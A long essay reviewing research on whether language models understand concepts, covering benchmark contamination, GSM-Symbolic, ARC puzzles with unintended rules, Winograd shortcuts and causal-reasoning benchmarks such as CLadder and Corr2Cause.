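Feynman's students could define Brewster's angle perfectly but couldn't use it, so a correct definition is not a keystone for people. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point, noting that students memorise definitions to pass exams. It also objects that Mancoridis and colleagues gave the tasks to no human comparison group and that doubling the rates makes them harder to read. The objection to doubling is fair, but the post then halves all three rates in the table, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only one, so it gives a failure rate of 20% for generating and editing when the correct figure is 40%.

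Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by running a simulation with stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further classification questions correctly, so a weak keystone is less likely to explain the whole gap. However, getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would do so only about 35% of the time.

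The lack of a human group matters more, because some of the tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. One game theory task requires a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Many economics students who understand Pareto optimality would get that wrong on a first attempt. Nobody can tell how much of the 40% is specific to machines without knowing how often people fail. Even so, it would be surprising if people who could define a haiku failed to complete one as often as some of these models did.

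The models also did much better than chance when classifying, so they had at least a partial grasp of many concepts. As Keller and Eisenmann warn, one kind of failure should not be treated as the absence of an ability. The results support the reporting thesis, because readers learn more from separate scores for defining and using concepts than from one score for "knowing game theory".

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the full test on the leading models of 2026. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) suggests that related gaps persist. It finds that models know the field's terms well and notice when one appears in the wrong context, but judge definitions unreliably. They overlook omissions and reject some correct definitions because of connections they have made up. The 94.2% figure covers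 only writing definitions, so it may overstate how well models handle them.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models that take both images and text can follow a path through a picture. Giving the models a step-by-step procedure, written either by a person or by the models themselves, did not make them trace reliably as the pictures became denser. A model can have the right procedure and be unable to carry it out on an image, just as someone can know how to juggle and still drop the balls, so this gap probably has little to do with hollow definitions.

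Familiar wording helps models apply a procedure, which suggests that recall plays a part. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test in which GPT-4 had to decode a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, although the decoding steps were the same. Reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is.

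### Checking whether a model has seen the answer

A right answer looks the same whether a model retrieved it or worked it out. The best-known worry is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Researchers can check for this directly by searching the training text for long runs of words from the test. Outsiders can seldom do this for leading models, because developers rarely release the text. A search for exact words will also miss paraphrases and translations. Researchers can instead give a model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also test with material newer than the model's training data, as Mancoridis and colleagues did by taking some of their poems from recent competitions. Finding contamination with these methods is easier than ruling it out.

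Another approach is to alter the questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems, into templates. Maya's question would become "[name] has x boxes of y pencils and gives away z", with the answer x × y − z. They generated 50 versions of each question with new names and numbers and tested 25 models on them. Accuracy was lower on the new versions than on the originals, which they took as evidence that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

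That conclusion has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. This matters because fifty versions of one question are not independent tests, and a few awkward questions can make a chance difference look systematic. The change in accuracy was significant in only 8 of the 20 models. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the significance in 4 of those 8.

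The remaining drops had several likely causes. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, seemed to have trouble with arithmetic, since its drop disappeared when it could write a program for a computer to run. Google's gemma-2b seemed to lose track of which number belonged to which object, and it improved when the prompt made it list the quantities first. Just two models had drops that Długosz and colleagues could attribute only to the repetition of learned patterns. They did not test more recent models or any with more than 30 billion parameters.

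*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) gives a reason not to attribute the whole drop to poor arithmetic. It compared reasoning in words with writing code on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. If poor arithmetic caused the drop, writing code should have reduced it. The drop was slightly smaller with reasoning in words, although the differences were not statistically significant.

A non-significant drop in one model may still be real, and larger studies can detect smaller effects. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) translated the 100 templates to cover 15 languages and tested newer openly available models. Across 705 model-language pairs, accuracy was 3.14 percentage points lower on the altered questions than on the originals, and the drop was no smaller for better models.

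Memorised answers are probably not the main reason for that drop. GSM8K was written in English, so models that had memorised its answers should lose most when the English questions change. But the drop was smallest in English, at 1.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 4.0), and largest in Russian, at 5.5 points. Translations of some GSM8K questions have been available for years, so contamination could have spread to other languages, but that wouldn't explain why the drop was smallest in English.

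Changing the names and numbers in a question also doesn't reveal whether a model has memorised its template. A model that has memorised the template of Maya's question will get every version right and may still fail a problem with a different structure. Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not rule out this kind of memorisation.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changes the rules of arithmetic instead, keeping the GSM8K word problems but giving each one its own definitions of plus, minus, times and divide. In one problem, a + b might mean the ordinary sum minus 2. If Ryan has 20 more marbles than Karl, who has 5, the answer becomes 23 and a memorised 25 is wrong. A model that gets 23 has followed the rules it was given. A failure is harder to interpret, because people who understand addition would also slip if somebody redefined it for each question.

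### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers with access to a model's training data can investigate which documents contributed to an answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) does this for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It ranks documents from a sample of 2.5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. The ranking uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had been given more or less weight in training.

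For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents, and these documents mostly differed from one question to the next. For mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, and they often showed how to solve that type of problem, in formulas or in code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents, which is much closer to working out an answer with a stored method than to retrieving it.

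This is some of the best evidence against the view that language models only retrieve, but it is limited. The sample was a small part of the training data, so it could have missed an influential document containing the answer. Influence functions are also approximate, and the problems were easy ones of a few fixed types. A model could have learned a procedure for finding the slope of a line and still be no better than Feynman's engineering student at recognising an unfamiliar case where it applies.

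A model may also use both retrieval and calculation to produce a single answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research on the internal workings of these models and finds that, unlike human cognition, they use many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. There may then be no clear answer to whether a model recalled something or worked it out, and researchers would do better to ask how much of its accuracy remains when recall can't help. They can estimate this by changing the question or by removing memorised content from the model's weights.

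### Recall as part of expertise

Showing that a model recalled something doesn't show that it didn't understand it, though critics of language models sometimes write as if it did. Feynman's polaroid question is a good counterexample to that view. To find the direction of polarisation from a single strip, the students needed to know that light reflected at a certain angle is polarised, and which way. A student with excellent general reasoning who had never learned this would have had little chance. Feynman's students knew the direction from memory, while he admits he has to think about it. They failed because they didn't see that light reflected off the bay was an example.

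A doctor likewise needs to remember many diseases before she can recognise one in a patient, and nobody thinks less of her diagnosis because she recalled the disease from a textbook. Chen and colleagues assume that an account of understanding should explain what, if anything, is deficient about mere retrieval. In Brazil, the missing ability was telling when a stored fact applied. A report on a model should therefore score recall separately, and a high score should not count against the model. But readers should not take that score as a measure of how well the model uses what it recalls.

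People are also poor judges of what they can explain. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for how devices work than for facts, procedures or the plots of films.

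The illusion differs from potemkin understanding, because these people thought they could explain something and could not, whereas the models explained concepts well and then failed to apply them. But the illusion makes people's own sense of understanding a poor standard for judging machines. A fairer comparison would ask people to write the same definitions and complete the same haikus.

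## Abstraction, and how it differs from matching surface patterns

Feynman's students failed at abstraction because they did not represent the property that the water in the bay shares with every other "medium with an index", whatever each one looks like. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) describes abstract reasoning as working out a rule from limited experience and applying it to new situations.

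Suppose someone asks LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two systems that predict how far things fall, about cars instead. When a car brakes steadily, it stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2 × a)

where v is its speed in metres per second and a is the rate at which it slows, in metres per second per second. If a is 5, a car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in 10 metres, and one travelling at 20 stops in 40. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, just as doubling the time quadruples how far an object falls.

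Neither system can detect this similarity. An engineer could adapt EQUATION to braking by changing one number (0.5 × g becomes 0.1), whereas LOOK-UP would need a whole new table. But the engineer has to notice that the two cases are alike, because EQUATION represents only what all falls have in common, not what they share with braking.

A third system, RATIO, could do better. Given a list of measurements, it divides each distance by the time or speed, then by its square, and so on, until the result is the same for every measurement. For falls of 1, 2 and 3 seconds (4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres), dividing by the square gives 4.9 every time. For cars at 10, 20 and 30 metres per second, it gives 0.1 every time. RATIO could then report that both distances grow with the square of the time or speed, so it has a very narrow capacity for abstraction.

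### Compression, categorisation and generalisation

Abstraction is easy to confuse with compression, because a rule is usually shorter than a list of the cases it covers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a tiny neural network that trains on a single grid puzzle and looks for the shortest description of it. It solves 20% of the puzzles in a well-known benchmark, so looking for a short description can sometimes lead to the rule. But a file-compression program would also shorten LOOK-UP's table, by exploiting repeated digits, and the shorter file would be no more help with cars. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe their puzzle solver, which uses built-in pattern-matchers to guide its search for the program that best compresses the examples.

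Categorisation is sorting cases into groups. A system could group stones and cars as "moving things" without representing anything about how far they travel.

A system can sometimes generalise without abstraction when the new cases share surface features with the old ones. It can also find the right rule and then misapply it, so poor results on new cases don't prove that abstraction is missing.

### How a shortcut passes a test

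BERT did well on a test of arguments by using words such as "not" as a shortcut. The Winograd schema challenge, which the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2012, was an early attempt to design a test without shortcuts. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", "it" refers to the cup. If the last word is "empty", "it" refers to the bottle. The designers tried to choose sentences whose pronouns a machine couldn't resolve by searching the web.

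Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* reports that the winner of a 2016 competition got 58% of the schemas right, when guessing would get about half. In 2020 GPT-3 got nearly 90%, and by 2021 the best models had reached about 97% on one set of schemas, roughly the human level. But many of the schemas allowed shortcuts after all. In one pair, the sports car passed the mail truck because "it" was going faster in one sentence and slower in the other. A model that has only learned to associate sports cars with "fast" and mail trucks with "slow" will correctly identify what "it" refers to in both.

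Swapping the vehicles would expose this shortcut. In "The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster", relying on the association between sports cars and speed would give the sports car, but the correct answer is the mail truck. The structure (whatever passes something is going faster than it) is the same in both versions.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tried a different remedy, collecting 44,000 new sentences, called WinoGrande, after discarding any that a fairly simple AI method could solve. Models did much worse at first, but by 2021 the best were close to 90%, against 94% for people. The filter had removed sentences individually, which left some pairs incomplete. When other researchers kept only complete pairs and required both answers to be right, models did much worse than people. Some fall was inevitable, because guessing gets half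 of the single sentences right but only a quarter of the pairs. That doesn't explain why models fell so far behind people.

### A grid puzzle with two solutions

The best-known tests of abstraction avoid language. The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solvers need only ideas that most children have by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count small numbers.

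People usually see the grids as coloured squares, while models usually receive them as numbers, one for each colour. The difference matters in the following puzzle, which is simplified from one in ConceptARC, a related set of easier puzzles. Each grid is a single row, and the answer is a single square.

| Grid | Colours | Numbers | Middle square | Number rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Blue, yellow, cyan | 1 4 8 | Yellow (4) | Yellow (4) |
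| Example 2 | Green, green, grey, green, green | 3 3 5 3 3 | Grey (5) | Grey (5) |
| Test 1 | Red, magenta, brown | 2 6 9 | Magenta (6) | Magenta (6) |
| Test 2 | Orange, red, brown | 7 2 9 | Red (2) | Orange (7) |

The designer's rule is to pick the middle square. The number rule is to pick the second smallest of the numbers that occur least often, or the only such number if there is just one. Both rules fit the two examples and give the right answer to the first test, but they give different answers to the second. For the original puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave essentially this number rule and the correct answer.

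### Do models state the intended rule?

That example comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, in which Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked how often models solve such puzzles with a rule the designers did not intend. They used all 480 tests in ConceptARC, which covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. They gave each test to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, once as numbers and once as images. The models had to return both the finished grid and the rule in words.

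The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule used the designers' concept, an unintended rule fitted the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule didn't fit them. Four of the researchers independently classified 192 of the rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. The results below are for models that could also write and run Python code.

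| Model | Correct grids, from numbers | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Correct grids, from images | Intended rules, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People in an earlier study, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right, and only about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. So o3 matched people on accuracy, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one.

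Some of these rules came close to the intended concept. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on the examples because a partly covered shape has cells missing. It would also have worked on all three test grids, so an accuracy score on that puzzle could not have distinguished Claude's rule from the intended one.

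The human comparison is weaker than the 7% figure suggests. The earlier study collected no rules for wrong answers, and Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the human rules for correct ones. If the unclassified rules were like the rest, the human figure would be about 9%. If they were all unintended or incorrect, it would be about 26%, close to o3's. The second case is unlikely, because people often write vaguely about rules they have understood, but the true gap could be smaller than it looks.

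A model's stated rule also may not be the one it used. The rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases, but a model could have found the answer in some other way and then described it. The rules also varied when Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tests three times. Only a little over half of the rules they could compare fell into the same class every time. The 27% is therefore best read as how often a model states such a rule, not as evidence of a fixed strategy.

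### Why accuracy misleads in both directions

When the models received numbers, accuracy overstated how often they had found the intended rule. Numbers have an order and are odd or even, so they contain regularities that the designers didn't intend and that a solver who sees only colours can't use.

When the models received images, accuracy understated their ability to abstract. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the tests but produced the correct grid for only 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 77% of Gemini's answers. A person with poor eyesight might make the same errors while still understanding "inside and outside".

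Small details of marking can also change the score. Without Python, Claude's accuracy on puzzles given as numbers rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted grids in the wrong format, such as ones with extra brackets. A report on abstraction should therefore give at least three results: how often the system states the right rule, how often it applies that rule correctly, and how both change with the format.

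### Where the ARC benchmarks stand

All three models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones have done far better on the ARC series. In March 2026, The Decoder described the first two versions as effectively saturated, largely thanks to extra software built around the models. An early version of o3 had already scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. In ARC Prize, a yearly competition run by the benchmark's makers, the best score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

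ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the makers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its earlier reasoning between moves. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard software, at 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that software and 100% when it could keep its reasoning.

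These gaps are another case of the test format hiding ability. A person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made the same point about an earlier model, GPT-5.6. The two settings let the model keep its reasoning and condense long conversations.

A system that only stored answers couldn't get 91% on hidden puzzles that each follow a different rule. But the makers of ARC think that models have become familiar with its style. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model's training included a good deal of ARC data, but say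 they can't tell how much that helped. So a high score on ARC-AGI-2 shows that a system can find new rules of a familiar kind, but is weaker evidence that it can find rules of an unfamiliar kind.

ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence, partly because it records every move. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do by blind trial and error. It also wrote compact notes on how the objects in each game behaved and what to do next. The most natural explanation is that it used something like an abstract model of the game. However, the games have fixed rules and goals and involve no chance, and ARC Prize does not claim that solving them amounts to general intelligence.

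Another way to check for surface rules is to use more test grids for each puzzle. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, with ten test grids each, from the 16 ConceptARC concepts. They tested models whose weights are public, which are generally weaker than the leading commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

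This doesn't show that the models had the wrong rule for the other puzzles, since getting all ten right is again a demanding standard. The differences between concepts are more informative. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right when the concept was the centre of something and 33% when it was counting, in the same format. A single abstraction score would hide that difference, which is a reason to apply the reporting thesis within each capacity as well as between capacities.

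### Who decides which rule is the deep one?

A critic could object that "surface" and "deep" only describe what the tester had in mind, since any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. For a system that receives 1 4 8, numerical order is as much a part of the puzzle as position, and "pick the second smallest" is a rule that fits the examples. Beger and colleagues partly agree, calling unintended rules a mismatch with human concepts rather than an error. They also note that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if given numbers. Part of the gap between 27% and 7% may come from what each solver was shown.

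The best reply is that a tester can say in advance which changes should not affect the answer, then make them and see which rules still work. The tester chooses the changes, but whether a rule still works is a matter of fact. In the middle-square puzzle, the tester could assign the numbers to the colours at random. Picking the middle square would still give the right answer every time, while the number rule would often fail.

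An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, built an experiment on this idea. They taught two small language models, T5 and GPT-2, to translate artificial sentences into a logical notation. The researchers made three versions of the task:

- **Task B**, the one they tested, used one set of words and a certain grammar. Its training sentences were too simple for a model to learn the whole grammar from them.
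- **Task A** had the same grammar as task B but completely different words.
- **Task C** had the same words as task A, but the order of the symbols in its translations was reversed.

Practice on task A made T5 and GPT-2, both tiny models by current standards, much more accurate on task B, even though every meaningful word was different. T5's accuracy rose from 18.7% to 71.9%, and GPT-2's from 8.0% to 47.9%. If the models had learned only which words go together, this practice should not have helped. Practice on task C gave no benefit (16.0% for T5 and 8.1% for GPT-2), so the gain did not come from practice in general.

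Testers choose which changes to make, but the choice need not be arbitrary, because they can base it on the conditions in which people will use the system. The rule they had in mind may also not be the most reliable one. In research on proteins, for instance, a pattern that no person would have thought of might hold in more cases than a familiar concept. A report should state under which changes the system's answers stayed correct, so that readers can compare those changes with the ones they expect to meet.

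The falling-objects example shows why no single rule is deepest for every purpose. RATIO would also match falls and braking cars with square carpets, since a carpet's area grows with the square of its side. But falls and stops share something that carpets lack, a speed that changes at a constant rate. On a dry road with good brakes, either rule predicts the stopping distance. If the brakes overheat and the car slows less and less sharply, the squared relation fails, and only the constant-rate rule would let a driver anticipate this. A driver therefore has good reason to call that rule deeper, although it doesn't help a carpet fitter calculate areas.

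## Causal reasoning, and how it differs from repeating causal facts

A driver whose brakes overheat needs causal reasoning to work out how that change will affect the car. Causal reasoning is easy to confuse with recall because people have written down so many causal facts. A language model that says smoking causes lung cancer may only be repeating a very common sentence.

### Three levels of causal question

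The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls the ladder of causation. Association is about which observed things go together. Intervention is about what happens when somebody changes something. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Countries that eat more chocolate per person also tend to have more Nobel laureates per person. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, think national wealth is a reasonable explanation for both, and they build a toy model of this from three fair coins. Suppose the coins settle whether a country is rich, whether its people like chocolate and whether it funds research. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and likes chocolate, and it has many laureates if it is rich and funds research.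 Three coins give eight equally likely countries:

| Country | Rich | Likes chocolate | Funds research | Eats a lot of chocolate | Many laureates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| E, F, G, H | No | Either | Either | No | No |

For association, we look at the countries that eat a lot of chocolate, A and B. One of the two has many laureates, so

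P(many laureates | a lot of chocolate) = 1/2

For intervention, suppose a free chocolate programme makes all eight countries eat a lot. This changes the chocolate column and nothing else. A and C still have many laureates and the other six still don't, so

P(many laureates | do(a lot of chocolate)) = 2/8 = 1/4

The "do" means that somebody has set the value rather than observed it. Anyone who predicted the programme's effect from the observed figure would expect twice as many successful countries as there would be.

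For a counterfactual, suppose we know that a certain country eats a lot of chocolate and has many laureates. Would it have had many laureates if it had eaten little chocolate? We first use the facts to work out what the country is like. Only A fits, so the country must be rich and fund research. We then change its chocolate consumption and leave the rest alone. Finally, we apply the rule for laureates again. A rich country that funds research has many, so the probability is 1. If we instead made a randomly chosen country eat little chocolate, the probability that it would have many laureates would be 1/4.

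We could not have predicted the programme's effect from the last two columns alone. In a rival model, chocolate does produce laureates. Half of the countries that eat a lot of it have many laureates, as do one in six of those that eat little. That model gives the same observations (one country with both, one with only chocolate, one with only laureates and five with neither), but it predicts 1/2 after the programme. Zečević and colleagues cite a general theorem that observations cannot settle causal questions without further causal assumptions.

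Rats seem to be sensitive to the difference between observing and intervening. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, describe an experiment in which rats learned that a light led to both a noise and food. When the rats later heard the noise by itself, they searched for food. When they made the noise themselves by pressing a lever, they searched less, which would be expected if they understood that the lever, not the light, had caused the noise. The result doesn't show that rats can plan an intervention to get food.

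### What would have happened on the Moon

EQUATION gives 19.6 metres for a fall of 2 seconds. On the Moon, where gravity accelerates objects at about 1.62 metres per second per second, the object would have fallen 0.5 × 1.62 × 2² = 3.24 metres in that time. LOOK-UP has no entry for this because all its measurements come from Earth. EQUATION gives the right answer if someone replaces 9.8 with 1.62, but nothing in the formula represents how g depends on where the object is, so the person who knows which number to change does an important part of the causal reasoning.

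In *Making Things Happen* (2005), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a good explanation must let us answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions, by showing how the outcome would change if we intervened on the factors it mentions. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down wouldn't cause one, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. On this view, someone shows that they understand why something happened by answering such what-if questions correctly.

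Woodward requires the relationship to hold only under some range of interventions, not all of them, so our two systems differ in degree. LOOK-UP can output how far the object would have fallen if the drop had lasted 3 seconds instead of 2. EQUATION can also do this for 2.5 seconds and, with help, for the Moon, but neither system can output what would have happened with a parachute.

A designer could also add a column of Moon distances to LOOK-UP, which would then answer the Moon question correctly by retrieval. A correct answer to a what-if question is therefore good evidence of causal reasoning only if the system had no stored answer.

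### Are language models causal parrots?

Zečević and colleagues suspect that language models are like LOOK-UP with the extra column. In their example, a scientist can discover from measurements that air gets colder with altitude, but a language model can find this stated in a Wikipedia article. The theorem about observations is then no obstacle, because the text already contains causal conclusions that other people reached. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained the relevant causal fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They call such models causal parrots.

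They admit that proving this would be extremely difficult, because it would require tracing the facts in the training data and showing that those facts were the best answers under the training objective. It should be easier to refute. A model would do so by reliably answering causal questions whose answers could not have been in its training text, such as questions about invented things or events after its training.

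Some of their own results point that way. In one test, they gave models short causal chains between made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, which no article had ever described, and asked what caused what. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, but GPT-4 got all six.

Someone who favours the parrot view could reply that GPT-4 had stored the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. It probably had, but this reply changes the claim, because applying a stored rule to new things means working out an answer, as in the problem about Maya's pencils, rather than repeating one. People who study causal inference also learn its rules from textbooks, so if using a learned rule counts as parroting, most human experts are parroting too, and no test result could refute the parrot view.

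Chi, Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Language models predict each word from earlier ones, but sentences often mention an effect before its cause, as in "the school closed because of the rain". They think models therefore depend on memorised causal knowledge. The argument is weak, because people also hear sentences one word at a time. It also relies on inferring what a trained model can do from its training objective, which Millière and Buckner call a fallacy.

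Chi and colleagues also tested four models, all now old, on CausalProbe 2024, a set of questions about news articles published after the models' training data ended. All four did worse than on earlier benchmarks, and the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored below 70% on the hard version. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to the freshness of the news, but the hard version also contains misleading false causes, so the questions may just have been harder.

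### Inferring causes from correlations

A tester can keep memorised facts out of a question by replacing its subject matter with letters. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this in Corr2Cause, a benchmark of more than 200,000 questions. Each question lists all the correlations among two to six variables, states that there are no hidden variables, and asks whether a causal claim follows.

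Suppose A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. If C caused both A and B, or if the causes ran in a chain through C, then A and B would normally correlate. The only remaining arrangement is that A and B both cause C, so "A directly causes C" follows. Now suppose all three correlate, but A and B become independent once we know C. A might cause C, which causes B. B might cause C, which causes A. Or C might cause both. "A directly causes C" is true in only one of these arrangements, so it doesn't follow. A program can find every arrangement that fits the correlations and mark a claim valid only if it is true in all of them.

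The first results were poor. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29, while random guessing scored about 20. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the valid claims and accepts few invalid ones. Models that Jin and colleagues trained on the questions did much better, and the best scored 95. But its score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the causal claims, and to 68 when they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z. Renaming the variables would not affect someone who had learned to infer causes from correlations.

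Later work suggests that some models failed because they lacked a procedure. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, led models through the steps of a standard algorithm for the task, one question at a time. This improved the scores of five models, and the results held up when the variables were renamed or the claims reworded. The models could carry out the steps, but the researchers had chosen them. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) compares reasoning models, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with conventional ones on Corr2Cause and looks for the steps that give the reasoning models their advantage.

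### What a score of 90% on CLadder means

CLadder, another benchmark from 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. A program picks a causal graph (a diagram of what causes what) and some probabilities, computes the answer to a causal question, and turns everything into a short story with a yes-or-no question. Some versions use nonsense words or causal links that contradict common sense, so remembered facts won't help. Early models scored slightly above chance, while current reasoning models regularly score over 90%.

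In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and found that many can be answered with a shortcut. A question might give a 40% chance of recovery without a treatment and 65% with it, then ask whether the treatment would increase the chance of recovery. Comparing the two numbers almost always gives the right answer, even when the question contains five more probabilities and a causal graph. In the chocolate example, that comparison (1/6 against 1/2) would wrongly suggest that chocolate produces laureates. A sound test would contain many cases like this, where the comparison gives the wrong answer.

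Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that cannot reason about causes, on surface features of CLadder's questions, and it scored 87%. An earlier analysis had rated CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts, so shortcuts can be hard to find.

They then removed information from the questions and retested five leading models. Without the background conditions and the causal graph, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That mostly confirms the flaw in the test, because a competent reasoner wouldn't need the graph either if comparing two numbers gives the answer. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. This is better evidence that the models use cues other than the causal problem, although some of that margin may come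 from sensible guesses about familiar subjects.

Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely scored high because they saw CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns. These patterns are easy to learn, since four small models that started near chance all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples. But this explanation fits less well with their results on *CounterBench* (2025), a benchmark of counterfactual questions about things with nonsense names. Every leading model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what guessing would give, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. If the language models had learned the same surface patterns as the random forest, they should have done well too.

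It is also odd that every leading model scores at chance on CounterBench when GPT-4 could follow causal chains between invented things in 2023. Someone should check the benchmark's wording and answer key before anyone concludes that the models can't reason about counterfactuals. For now, a 90% score on CLadder is weak evidence that a model can do formal causal inference, and the CounterBench scores are not strong evidence that it can't.

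*METER* (2026) avoids one of CLadder's problems by discarding questions that models could answer without reading the accompanying text. It asks questions at every level of the ladder about the same text. Irrelevant details often misled models when they had to identify causes, and at the higher levels their answers often departed from the text.

Splitting the task into stages would make such failures easier to interpret. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) divides counterfactual reasoning into four stages: identifying the relevant variables, working out which cause which, specifying the change, and computing the result. EQUATION covers only the last stage, and the person who enters 1.62 does the other three.

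### Why good decisions in a changing world require causal information

Researchers can also study causal knowledge through decisions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent (any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal) must have learned if it keeps making good decisions under distribution shift. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is tested on.

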